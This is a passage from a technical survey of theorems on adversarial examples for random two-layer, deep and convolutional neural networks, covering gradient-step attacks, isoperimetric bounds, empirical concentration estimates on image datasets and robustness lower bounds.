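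For the shifted softplus function, c² is 0.29 and R is about 860. With m = d, the proof's bound on V falls below c/4 only when d reaches about 2.6 × 10¹¹. The argument needs s‖∇f(x)‖² to be only 4√log(1/γ), and reducing it to this value lowers R to 32 and the required d to about 1.8 × 10⁸. The limiting formula of Montanari and Wu, which assumes Gaussian output weights, gives a failure probability of 1% at ε ≈ 2.5. Theorem 1 therefore has a much faster rate than their explicit theorem but the same weakness at ordinary sizes, since it applies only in dimensions larger than those of any image.

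The ReLU constants are far worse. In the argument for wide networks, the bound on V contains the term

20 (R log²(Rm) √(log(d)/d))^(1/4)

The proof guarantees a gradient of length at least 1/4, so V should be at most about 1/8. Even with R = 1 and all the logarithms replaced by 1, this requires d ≥ 160⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. For narrow networks, the bound on V is 60/log d, which falls to 1/8 only at d = e⁴⁸⁰, a number with 209 digits. The theorem as printed therefore doesn't apply to any existing network, although replacing the margin 1/log³(d) by a constant would avoid the e⁴⁸⁰ threshold.

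### Two kinds of bound, neither stronger than the other

The table compares the theorems for random two-layer networks, omitting constants. Here ξ is the small probability that Montanari and Wu's explicit theorem takes as given.

| Theorem | Activation | Width | Perturbation size | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham (gradient flow) | ReLU | growing, but negligible compared with d | √log d | tends to zero |
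| Bubeck and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Lipschitz and smooth | from log³(1/γ) up to nearly exp(d/log(1/γ)) | √log(1/γ) | γ, as small as exp(−min(m^(1/3), √d, d/log m)) |
| Bubeck and colleagues, Theorem 2 | ReLU | from log⁶(d) log(1/γ) up to about exp(d^0.24) for fixed γ | √log(1/γ) | γ, as small as exp(−min(m/log⁶d, d/log³d, d/(log d · log⁴m))) |
| Montanari and Wu, explicit theorem | Lipschitz, slope continuous almost everywhere | any width above a threshold | √log(1/ξ) | 3ξ + d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4) |

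A network with d = 10⁹ and m = exp(d²) is far too wide for either theorem of Bubeck and colleagues. The explicit theorem of Montanari and Wu still bounds its failure probability if d exceeds the unknown threshold. That theorem also covers activations such as the leaky ReLU max(t, t/10), which is neither smooth nor the standard ReLU.

At widths where both approaches apply, the covering argument gives much smaller failure probabilities for comparable perturbations. When m = d and the perturbation size is of order √log d, Montanari and Wu obtain a failure probability of order d^(−1/4), or d^(−1/2) from their more flexible lemma. Setting γ = d^(−K) in Theorem 1 gives d^(−K) for any fixed K, and a larger K increases only the constant in the step size.

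The two results also assume different output weights, so neither formally implies the other. This difference matters less, because Bubeck and colleagues say that their proof extends to Gaussian output weights with minor modifications, and their experiments with such weights gave qualitatively similar results.

The faster rate is useful when we attack many inputs of the same network. If we fix N inputs before drawing the weights, and the attack fails on each with probability at most γ, then by the union bound it succeeds on all of them with probability at least 1 − Nγ. For 10,000 images and γ = 10⁻⁶, the probability that the attack fails on any image is at most 1%. With a failure bound of 5% per image, the union bound gives no guarantee, and Markov's inequality limits only the share of images on which the attack fails.

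Bubeck and colleagues point out that, for ReLU networks, controlling every direction in the ball also shows that a step along u = Σ aᵢwᵢ would flip the sign of the output. Since u depends on the network but not on the input, the same perturbation, up to sign, works for most inputs. Practitioners have also found such universal perturbations for trained networks.

The universal perturbation points along u regardless of the input, so it has to be about 41% longer than a perturbation along the gradient. The vector u has length about 1, and its inner product with the gradient is about 1/2 because half the neurons are active. A step along u therefore changes the output by about 0.5 per unit of length, compared with 0.71 for a step along the gradient.

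### What 10,000 successes can measure

The simulations by Bubeck and colleagues used ReLU networks with d between 10 and 500 and m between 10 and a million. The linear approximation explains why the smallest step size that flipped the sign stayed roughly constant. It is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖², which for ReLU is about √2|Z| for a standard Gaussian Z, so its average is about 1.13 at every size. (The averages in the paper leave out attempts in which no step below 20 worked.)

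Because the step size could be as large as 20, it was easy for all 10,000 attempts at each size above d = m = 50 to succeed. With a gradient of length 0.7, a step of 20 moves the input by about 14, which is twice the input's length at d = 50 and 63% of it at d = 500. If the network were exactly linear, a perturbation of length 14 would fail with probability around 10⁻⁴⁵, so we would expect no failures in any number of attempts that a computer could run. The average smallest step shows that most of the successful perturbations were much shorter than the cap allowed, but not how often a perturbation of length 2 or 3 fails.

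One could estimate the failure probability at size ε from the same data, as the share of attempts whose smallest successful perturbation is longer than ε. This estimate ignores cases in which the sign flips back before the step ends. But the paper gives only averages and standard deviations, so readers can't work out how the failure probability depends on ε.

Even a test with a sensible cap would leave statistical uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 10,000 successes without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%, but would not distinguish a rate of 0.01% from a rate of 10⁻⁴⁵.

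The 10,000 attempts at each size are not independent, because they use 100 networks with 100 inputs each. If the attack either succeeded on every input or failed on every input for any given network, the experiment would amount to 100 trials, and 100 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

ReLU networks fall between these extremes. All inputs to a ReLU network share a random offset, which comes from its neurons' positive average output. In high dimension, this offset gives the network's outputs on two random inputs a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. In the Gaussian limit, at the perturbation size where 1% of attempts fail overall, the attack fails on about 0.2% of inputs to a network with no offset and about 4% of inputs to a network whose offset is two standard deviations from zero. The 10,000 attempts therefore measure a 1% failure rate only about as precisely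 as 2,400 independent attempts would.

Drawing a new network for every attempt would remove this problem and, for two-layer networks, would take little extra computation. Exponentially small failure rates would still be impractical to measure by counting failures. To show with 95% confidence that an attack fails less than once in a million attempts, we need about three million networks without a failure. At d = 784, a failure probability of exp(−√d) is about 7 × 10⁻¹³, and the same test would need more than four trillion networks.

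## Deep and convolutional random networks

A deep network composes several nonlinear layers, and a gradient step works only if the composition stays nearly linear along that step. We write ℓ for the number of hidden layers and m₁, …, m_ℓ for their widths, so the two-layer networks above have ℓ = 1. All weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance equal to one divided by the number of inputs to their layer. The input x is again fixed, with length √d.

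### ReLU networks of fixed depth

Daniely and Schacham's theorem covers deep ReLU networks only if each layer is much narrower than the one before it. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, need a much milder condition. Let m_min and m_max be the smallest and largest of the numbers d, m₁, …, m_ℓ, and choose a tolerated failure probability δ. If

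m_min ≥ c₁ (log m_max)^c₂ · log(1/δ)

then a single gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − δ, and the perturbation size is at most c₃√log(1/δ). The new output is also at least as far from zero as the old one. The constants depend only on the depth. The exponent c₂ is proportional to ℓ, and c₃ grows exponentially with ℓ.

This is a non-asymptotic bound with unspecified constants. Solving the condition for δ gives a failure probability as small as exp(−m_min/(c₁(log m_max)^c₂)), which is nearly exponential in the width of the narrowest layer. The proof takes c₂ = 240ℓ, however, and replaces c₁ by (Cℓ)^(240ℓ). Even with C = 1, a two-layer network with m = d then needs about 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons. In wider two-layer networks, the condition limits the width to about exp(d^0.004), compared with exp(d^0.24) in the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues. (The printed proof also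 uses a step that is longer than the theorem states by a factor of log d. A large enough constant in place of log d would do.)

### Why the narrowest layer matters

To show that the gradient hardly changes near x, Bartlett and colleagues write the difference between the gradients at x and at a nearby point y as a sum with one term per layer. The term for layer j contains the neurons in that layer that switch on or off between x and y, multiplied by the earlier layers at y and the later layers at x. Each term must be small for every y in a ball, so the proof again needs a finite net and a union bound.

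A net over the input ball would be too large. If d = 150,528 and a hidden layer has 1,000 neurons, the concentration inequalities for that layer fail with probability of order exp(−1,000), while the net has at least exp(150,528) members. The proof therefore starts a new net at each layer that is narrower than all the layers before it. After a layer of 1,000 neurons, the image of the ball lies in a 1,000-dimensional space, where the logarithm of the net's size is about 1,000 times a logarithmic factor. Every layer before the next narrower one has at least 1,000 neurons, so its inequalities hold over the whole net with only a logarithmic loss.

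The narrowest layer also limits the distance over which the proof can show that the network is nearly linear. In a layer of m_j neurons, the signal has length of order √m_j, but the image of a ball of radius R can still have a radius of about R in its worst direction. So R must be small compared with √m_min. If one layer has 100 neurons, R must be small compared with 10, even if the input has length 388.

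### What depth does to the attack

The exponential growth of c₃ comes from bounding the output and the gradient separately. The paper's argument gives a much better result for their ratio. At a fixed input, the gradient has the same distribution as if independent coin flips determined which neurons are active. Given its length, its direction is therefore uniformly random. For ReLU networks f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ has the same distribution as for a linear classifier, at every depth and width (excluding the rare networks whose gradient is zero). If the network were linear along the step, the attack would fail with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²/2) at any depth.

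Depth shortens the distance over which the network is nearly linear. Bartlett and colleagues give an extreme example in which all ℓ hidden layers have the same width m, with ℓ ≥ d³ and m between (ℓd)²⁰ and exp(√ℓ). If d is large enough, then with probability at least 0.9 the outputs at any two inputs of equal length differ only by a fraction of order √(log d/d). The output therefore has the same sign everywhere, and no adversarial example exists. At d = 784, these conditions require at least 480 million layers, each with at least 10²³¹ neurons.

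The network is nearly constant because ReLU layers bring inputs closer together. If the angle between two inputs to a wide random layer is θ, the cosine of the angle between the outputs is close to

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ

Two perpendicular inputs are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 29 degrees after ten and about 5 degrees after a hundred.

We can use the same formula to estimate how deep the network can be before the gradient step stops working, although the paper does not do this. When the layers are very wide, the output is nearly a Gaussian process. A gradient step of size ε then changes the output by ε‖∇f(x)‖ times the product of the factors 1 − θ_j/π, where θ_j is the angle between the original and the altered signal entering hidden layer j. The first angle is about ε/√d and the later ones are slightly smaller, so the product is approximately (1 + ℓε/(3π√d))⁻³.

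| Hidden layers (d = 784, ε = 2) | Change in output, relative to a linear function | Estimated success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 80% | 89% |
| 100 | 18% | 28% |

A longer step can't make up for this, because when ℓ is large, no gradient step changes the output by more than about 1.4√d/ℓ times the length of the gradient. With 100 hidden layers and d = 784, this caps the success probability at about 30%. The attack therefore becomes unreliable at depths comparable to √d, far below d³.

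Montanari and Wu point out that the nearly constant network is a special case because it gives every input the same answer. If a network gives each answer on a non-negligible share of inputs, isoperimetry guarantees that adversarial examples exist. They expect a single gradient step to be less effective at finding them in deep networks, because the random function becomes rougher with depth.

### General activations at any width

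Montanari and Wu extend their first two-layer theorem to networks of any fixed depth. The conditions on the activation are the same, and it may differ from layer to layer. All widths must tend to infinity with d, but there is no restriction on how fast. The theorem again combines an explicit bound on the perturbation size with an asymptotic guarantee of success. For Lipschitz activations and step size s, the bound is

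ε ≤ C s (1 + √ln(1/δ))^(ℓ−1) (1 + ln(1/δ)/√d) P

with probability at least 1 − δ, where

P = (1 + 1/√(δm₁))^ℓ · (1 + 1/√(δm₂))^(ℓ−1) · … · (1 + 1/√(δm_ℓ))

and C depends on the activation and the depth. For activations that grow faster, the exponents in P are larger.

At d = 3,072, with 1,000 neurons in each layer and δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying C·s is 1.43 for one hidden layer, 56 for three and about 10¹¹ for ten. Montanari and Wu remark that the bound deteriorates when the depth is exponentially large in d, but it deteriorates at much smaller depths. Even with infinitely wide layers and C·s = 1, the bound exceeds the length of a 3,072-coordinate input once there are five hidden layers. This growth is a weakness of the bound, because the typical gradient of a random ReLU network shrinks by a factor of about √2 per layer.

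The success guarantee is the same as for two layers. The step sizes can stay below any cap that tends to infinity, but they again come from a diagonal argument, so the theorem does not specify a step size for any given d.

### How the induction carries errors forward

The proof follows the altered input through the network one layer at a time. Let g_j be the vector of inputs to the neurons of hidden layer j before the attack, and g′_j the same vector after it. The induction hypothesis is that

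g′_j = (1 − μ_j) g_j − β_j η_j − γ_j u_j

where η_j is the gradient of the output with respect to g_j, and u_j is a vector of fresh Gaussian noise. The coefficients μ_j and γ_j tend to zero in probability, while β_j, which measures the useful part of the attack, stays bounded in probability. With one hidden layer, this is the formula from the two-layer proof in a different normalisation.

To move to the next layer, with weight matrix W, Montanari and Wu condition on the only two products involving W that the argument has already used. These are W times the original signal, from the forward pass, and Wᵀ times η_{j+1}, from the backward pass. The rest of W is still Gaussian and independent of the earlier steps. Multiplying the altered signal by W gives a formula of the same form, with new coefficients μ_{j+1}, β_{j+1} and γ_{j+1}.

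At each layer, the new coefficients inherit the errors of the old ones. For example, γ_{j+1} measures the part of the altered signal leaving layer j that is perpendicular to the original signal, and it is small because μ_j, γ_j and the effect of β_j on a single neuron are small. The proof shows only that each of these quantities tends to zero in probability, so it gives no rate at layer j + 1 either. Computing β_{j+1} adds two further losses, one from a uniform central limit theorem for a six-parameter family of functions and one from another use of dominated convergence.

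The result is less precise than for two layers even in the limit. Montanari and Wu show that β_{j+1} is at least a positive constant times β_j, plus a random term whose distribution does not depend on the step size. A large enough step therefore outweighs the random terms, but the proof gives no formula for the success probability at a fixed step. This imprecision seems avoidable, because the random term comes from bounding two fluctuations separately, although they cancel to leading order.

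To get a rate, one would have to replace every limit in the induction with an inequality:

- The lengths of the signals and gradients in each layer need concentration bounds.
- The uniform central limit theorem needs an explicit maximal inequality. Symmetrization and Dudley's integral should provide one, since six parameters are hardly harder than three.
- The dominated convergence step needs a condition on the slope σ′ like the one on Q̃ in the explicit two-layer theorem.
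- One must then track how each layer magnifies the errors of the previous one. For Lipschitz activations, we would expect a constant factor per layer, and hence constants that grow exponentially with depth.

None of these steps looks impossible for Lipschitz activations and fixed depth, but Montanari and Wu do not carry them out. Daniely and Mehalel do not mention such a rate either in their February 2026 account of earlier work.

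### Convolutional networks: existence by rotation

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of its input. Suppose the input has n positions, each with c numbers called channels, so that d = nc. Because the positions share weights, a convolutional layer contains much less randomness than a fully connected layer of the same size, so the earlier proofs do not apply directly.

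Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoids following the signal through the layers. Suppose that the first layer is convolutional with Gaussian weights, that the activations are odd, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t) as for tanh, and that c is even. The later layers can have any depth and width. Write the input as a matrix X with one column per position, and let ‖X‖_sp be its largest singular value, the largest factor by which X stretches a vector. For any τ > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−τ²/32), either f(x) = 0 or there is an input with the opposite sign within distance

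τ‖X‖_sp/√(c − 2)

The proof rotates all n columns of X by the same c-dimensional rotation. The Gaussian weights of the first layer have no preferred direction, so rotating the input doesn't change the output's distribution. We can therefore fix the network and treat the input as randomly rotated. Since the network is odd, and negating every column is a rotation when c is even, the output is as likely to be positive as negative. The isoperimetric inequality for the group of rotations then implies that nearly every rotation lies close to one that gives the opposite sign. The proof doesn't identify that rotation, so it doesn't provide an attack.

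A fully connected network is the case n = 1, where the theorem gives an adversarial example within distance ε with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−ε²(d − 2)/(32d)). This distance is about four times that in the bound for a linear classifier. At d = 3,072, a failure probability of 1% requires ε = 13, or 24% of the input's length. The bound is weak, but it contains no unknown constant and holds for tanh networks of any depth and width. Because these networks are odd functions, they give both answers equally often, so extreme depth can't protect them as it protects ReLU networks.

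For convolutional networks, the distance depends on the input. A first layer that cuts a 224 by 224 colour image into 196 separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels has c = 768. With a failure probability of 1%, the distance is then 0.47‖X‖_sp. For an input of random noise, ‖X‖_sp is about 11% of the input's length, so the distance is about 5% of that length. If all the patches resemble each other, ‖X‖_sp is close to the full length and the distance can approach 47% of it. For a layer that slides over single pixels, c is only 3 and the approach gives nothing useful.

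ReLU networks are not odd functions, so Daniely has to show that their outputs take both signs often enough. He does this for constant depth, provided that the number of channels in every layer grows faster than log d and all columns of X have the same length. He draws √log c random rotations of the input and shows that, with probability tending to one, some of the outputs are positive and some negative. The guarantee is asymptotic, and the number of rotations grows extremely slowly with the number of channels. With 768 channels there are only two rotations, and ten would need about 10⁴³ channels.

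### One gradient step on a convolutional network

Daniely and Mehalel prove that a gradient-step attack also works on random convolutional networks, with a perturbation whose length does not grow with the input. The positions must form a finite commutative group, such as a grid whose edges wrap around. The network has a constant number of convolutional layers followed by one fully connected output. In every layer, including the input, the number of channels must be between a multiple of log n and n, and it may increase by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next. The activation must have bounded first and second derivatives and satisfy σ(0) = 0. Its slope may be zero at t or at −t but must not be close to zero at both. These conditions allow smooth versions of ReLU that pass through the origin, but not ReLU itself.

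As in the proofs for fully connected networks, the gradient at x must not be too short and must hardly change along the step. The main difficulty is bounding the largest singular value of each convolutional layer, viewed as a matrix. For 224 by 224 positions and 64 channels, this matrix acts on a space of 3.2 million dimensions. The shared weights have far too little randomness for an argument that uses a net over the unit sphere of that space.

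In the Fourier basis, a convolution maps each spatial frequency to itself, so the large matrix splits into separate blocks, one per frequency. With 64 input channels, each block acts on at most 128 dimensions, and the size of its net is exponential only in the number of channels. Daniely and Mehalel show that each block has bounded singular values except with probability 0.01/n, and a union bound over at most n frequencies covers the whole matrix. This union bound is one reason the number of channels has to be at least of order log n.

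Once the singular values are bounded, the change in the gradient is at most a constant times the largest entry of the gradients with respect to the layers' inputs. These gradients spread over so many coordinates that their largest entry tends to zero as n grows. The bound holds for every direction at once, so the proof needs no net over the altered inputs.

The theorem guarantees success with probability at least 0.95. Daniely and Mehalel get this bound by adding the failure probabilities of four events, allowing about 1% for each: the singular values are too large, the gradient is too short, one of its entries is too large, or the output is too large. The sum is slightly above 4%, which they round up to 5%. So 0.95 is a lower bound, not the limit of the success probability, and the actual probability for their long step may be much closer to one. The theorem also gives no convergence rate,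 because the guarantee stays at 0.95 however large the network becomes.

We can guarantee a higher probability by choosing smaller tolerances, but the proof then needs a much longer step, because it bounds the squared output with Markov's inequality and its lower bound on the gradient allows for a single dominant direction. With tolerance δ for each event, the argument gives a perturbation size that grows like δ^(−3/2), compared with √ln(1/δ) for a linear classifier. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% makes the step about 32 times longer.

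The constants are large even for a single convolutional layer. With the shifted softplus activation, the proof allows a perturbation of length up to about 29,500 and requires more than 10³² neurons. The theorem shows that the required distance does not grow with the input, but it does not establish whether an attack works on a network of ordinary size.

The following table compares the results for deep networks, again with ‖x‖ = √d.

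| Result | Architecture | Perturbation size | Attack found? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected ReLU, fixed depth, no exponential gap between widths | c₃√log(1/δ), with c₃ exponential in depth | yes, one gradient step | non-asymptotic, constants unspecified |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, general activations, fixed depth, any growing widths | below any cap that tends to infinity | yes, one gradient step of unspecified size | asymptotic |
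| Daniely, odd activations | convolutional first layer, then any layers | τ‖X‖_sp/√(c − 2) | no, existence only | non-asymptotic, failure at most 2 exp(−τ²/32) |
| Daniely, ReLU | convolutional, constant depth | the same formula, with τ growing faster than log c | no, existence only | asymptotic |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activations, constant depth, limited growth in channels | bounded by a constant that depends on depth and activation | yes, one gradient step | fixed confidence, 0.95 |

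## How near the decision boundary lies, whatever the attack

Most of the theorems so far bound how often one attack, the gradient step, fails. Other results bound the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the set of points where f = 0. If this distance is below ε, an adversarial example of size ε exists, even if no known attack finds it. If it is above ε, every attack of size ε fails. The upper bounds in this section assume random inputs, and the lower bounds assume random weights.

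### Isoperimetry for Gaussian inputs

Suppose that the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, whose length is close to √d. Let A be any set of inputs with probability p, and let A_ε contain every point within distance ε of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975) proved, states that

P(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, gives equality, because enlarging it by ε just moves the boundary by ε. Any other set of the same probability grows at least as fast.

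The dimension does not appear in the inequality, while the length of the input grows like √d. For a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so enlarging the error set by 4.65 covers 99% of inputs. Much rarer errors need only slightly larger perturbations:

| Probability of the error set | ε that reaches half of inputs | ε that reaches 99% | Share of length, d = 3,072 | Share of length, d = 150,528 |
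|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 7.08 | 12.8% | 1.8% |

We can also apply the inequality to the two answers of a network, positive and negative. If the network gives each answer on half of the inputs, at most a fraction 1 − Φ(ε) of all inputs are positive and farther than ε from every negative input, and the same holds with the signs exchanged. So at most a fraction 2(1 − Φ(ε)) of inputs, or 4.6% at ε = 2, resist every attack of size ε. The linear classifier attains this limit, so no balanced classifier is more robust on Gaussian inputs, however it was trained.

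Random ReLU networks are often unbalanced because of their random offset. A wide network whose offset is two standard deviations from zero gives one of its answers on only about 9% of inputs. Even so, the inequality guarantees that about 95% of inputs lie within distance 3 of an input with the other answer.

This guarantee does not help an attacker choose a direction. Take an error set that is a half-space of probability 1%, and an input at distance 2.33 from it. A random step of length 4.65 reaches the set only if it points within 60 degrees of the shortest path there. At d = 3,072, the probability of that is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. One gradient step is enough in this example because the boundary is flat. For a general classifier, isoperimetry does not rule out that the nearest error lies in a direction that no efficient algorithm finds. The theorems on gradient steps prove that an efficient algorithm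 does find a nearby error in the networks they cover.

### Spheres, cubes and image generators

In 2018 and 2019, several groups used such arguments to explain adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied data on two concentric spheres, with radii 1.0 and 1.3 according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019). A classifier must tell which sphere a point lies on, and a perfect one exists. For any model that makes errors, Gilmer and colleagues use the error rate to bound the average distance to the nearest error. For a given error rate, this distance is largest when the errors form a spherical cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. On a sphere rescaled to radius √d, an error rate of 1% gives an average distance of at most about 2.33 when the dimension d is large.

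They then trained three networks on the spheres and compared them with this limit. They estimated each error rate from a million random points and each average distance from 100 points, searching for errors with 1,000 small gradient steps. The results were so close to the limit that noise may have put some networks slightly beyond it. The search does not always find the nearest error, so it can overestimate the distance.

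*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves existence theorems for the sphere and for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, with bounds that do not depend on the shape of the boundary between the classes. The Gaussian inequality gives a simple version for the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube, and this map shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.5. If a set contains 1% of uniformly random images, then 99% of such images therefore lie within distance 1.86 of it. At d = 3,072, that distance is 5.8% of a typical image's length.

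In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi applied the same idea to image generators, networks that turn Gaussian noise into images. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and the classifier gets 1% of generated images wrong, then 99% of generated images lie within distance 4.65L of a misclassified one. The theorem covers only generated images, and its guarantee is useful only if L is small.

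Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) extended the argument to any input distribution. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates that theorem using the concentration function h(p, ε), the smallest probability that a set of probability at least p can have after it is expanded to include every point within ε. If a classifier errs with probability p, at least a fraction h(p, ε) of inputs lie within ε of a misclassified input. For Gaussian inputs, h(p, ε) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε), but nobody knows h exactly for photographs.

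### Images are much less concentrated than noise

The main objection is that real images may not be concentrated in this way. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian inputs with unequal variances. For Euclidean distance, the extended inequality divides ε by the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation, and a half-space facing that direction grows most slowly.

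This can remove the effect entirely. Suppose the inputs have total variance d = 3,072, with a quarter of it along one direction, such as overall brightness. The standard deviation in that direction is then 27.7 instead of 1. If the error set is the brightest 1% of inputs, it must expand by a distance of 129 to cover 99% of all inputs, which is more than twice the typical length of an input.

Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the concentration function from image datasets. They looked for a set that contains a required share of the images and gains as few images as possible when enlarged. They chose the set using half of the data and measured its growth on the other half. For attacks that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, they covered the dense clusters of images with high-dimensional rectangles and used everything outside the rectangles as the error set. Prescott and colleagues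 searched over half-spaces instead.

The table gives the share of test images that lie in the set before and after it is enlarged. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 small colour photographs, and SVHN house numbers.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Outside the rectangles | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.1% → 17.5% | 5.2% → 8.0% |
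| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.8% → 10.2% | 5.2% → 5.6% |

Any set found this way gives an upper estimate of the concentration function, so smaller numbers are more informative. A test on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates supports the half-space method. When each coordinate may change by one standard deviation, a set containing half of the data must grow to at least 84.13% of it. The half-space method found a set that grew to 84.18%, while the rectangle method found none that stayed below 100%.

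For Euclidean perturbations, Mahloujifar and colleagues used unions of balls. On CIFAR-10, a set containing 5.14% of the images grew to only 5.83% when expanded by a distance of 0.49. If the images were uniform noise, the cube inequality shows that a set of the same probability would grow to at least 34%. Mahloujifar and colleagues also report that Gilmer and colleagues had already found a set containing 1% of the MNIST images at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. For uniform noise, that average could be at most about 0.93.

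These sets show that isoperimetry can't explain the failures of trained classifiers on these datasets. With an error rate of 5% and pixel changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, no argument that uses only the error rate can prove that more than about 6% of images are vulnerable. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a robustly trained classifier with an error rate of 12.7%. Attacks of this size fooled it on 53% of images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, likewise says that the sphere theorem alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

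The estimates don't show that a robust classifier can be learned, however. A half-space of unusual images can be a robust error set even if no learning algorithm would produce a classifier that errs exactly there. Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the concentration function ignores the labels. If two classes form two Gaussian clusters, the most robust error set lies far from the boundary between them, in a region that any sensible classifier would label correctly.

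They therefore allowed only error sets whose images people find about as ambiguous as those that good classifiers get wrong. They measured ambiguity by how far human annotators disagreed with the official label. For CIFAR-10 classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%, this restriction lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 from 90% to 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%, so the labels explain part of the gap, but a large part remains.

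### A lower bound in the infinite-width limit

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, study how close the decision boundary can come to a fixed input when the weights are random. Their networks have ReLU activations and Gaussian weights, and may combine fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections. They let the width tend to infinity, so that f becomes a Gaussian process.

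For a fully connected network and any γ between 0 and 1, the output keeps its sign with probability at least 1 − γ at every point whose ℓ¹ distance from x, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, is less than

γ‖x‖√π / (12√ln(4d) + 8 ln d · √ln(2d) + 2√π)

An ℓ¹ ball of this radius contains a Euclidean ball with a radius √d times smaller. So when ‖x‖ = √d, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is at least of order 1, up to logarithmic factors, or 1/√d of the input's norm. The isoperimetric upper bounds are of the same order.

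The proof first conditions on the value of f(x), which leaves another Gaussian process. Dudley's entropy integral bounds the average of this process's maximum over the ball, and the Borell–TIS inequality gives a Gaussian tail bound on how far the maximum exceeds that average. The allowed distance is proportional to γ because the most likely reason for a nearby boundary is a small |f(x)|. Since f(x) has a smooth density around zero, the probability that |f(x)| is below a small t is proportional to t.

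The constants are all explicit but far from sharp. At d = 3,072 and γ = 5%, the formula guarantees an ℓ¹ distance of only 0.021 and a Euclidean distance of 0.0004. For a linear classifier, the boundary lies within 0.063 of the input with probability 5%.

We can remove nearly all of this gap by treating the Euclidean ball directly. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality states that if the differences between values of one Gaussian process have smaller variances than those of another, its average maximum is no larger. Using it to compare f with a random linear function, in place of Dudley's integral, gives

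P(boundary within distance r of x) ≤ r(√(2/π) + 1/√d) / (1 − r/√d)

At d = 3,072, this guarantees a distance of 0.061 with 95% probability. The calculation isn't in the paper, but it uses only the inequalities that De Palma and colleagues prove about the process, and it holds at every depth.

In convolutional networks, the guaranteed distance shrinks by a factor of √(pixels in the input / pixels in the last layer before flattening). The factor is 4 when the network reduces a 32 by 32 image to 8 by 8, and 32 when it averages the image down to a single pixel.

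The boundary is much farther away along a fixed direction. For fully connected networks, De Palma and colleagues show that a segment from x of length π‖x‖γ/(2 + π) crosses the boundary with probability at most γ. For γ = 5%, the segment's length is 3% of ‖x‖, or 1.7 at d = 3,072. They use Rice's formula, which gives the average number of zeros of a Gaussian process on an interval. The direction must be independent of the weights, which rules out the gradient direction.

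Their experiments support the scaling. They drew 200 random residual networks for each input dimension d and attacked each one at 10 random images. The median distance to the closest adversarial example, as a share of the input's length, fell in proportion to 1/√d from about d = 100 onwards. Training the networks on MNIST to tell odd from even digits left the distances for test images about the same, while training on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 reduced them by roughly a factor of three. Since these distances come from attacks, the true ones may be shorter.

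The guarantee also extends to one idealised kind of training. Suppose a random network generates the true labels, and we draw the classifier from the same distribution of networks, conditioned on matching those labels on the training inputs. Averaged over true functions, the classifier has the same distribution as an untrained network, so the guarantee holds. Real labels may not resemble the output of a random network, however, and De Palma and colleagues only conjecture that their result extends to networks trained by gradient descent.

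### A safe radius from the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is the largest ratio |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖ over all pairs of inputs. To change the sign of f(x), an attack must change the output by at least |f(x)|, so no attack of size less than

|f(x)| / Lip(f)

can succeed. This safe radius applies to finite networks. Once we know Lip(f) for one network, we can compute the radius for every input, including inputs that someone chose after seeing the weights.

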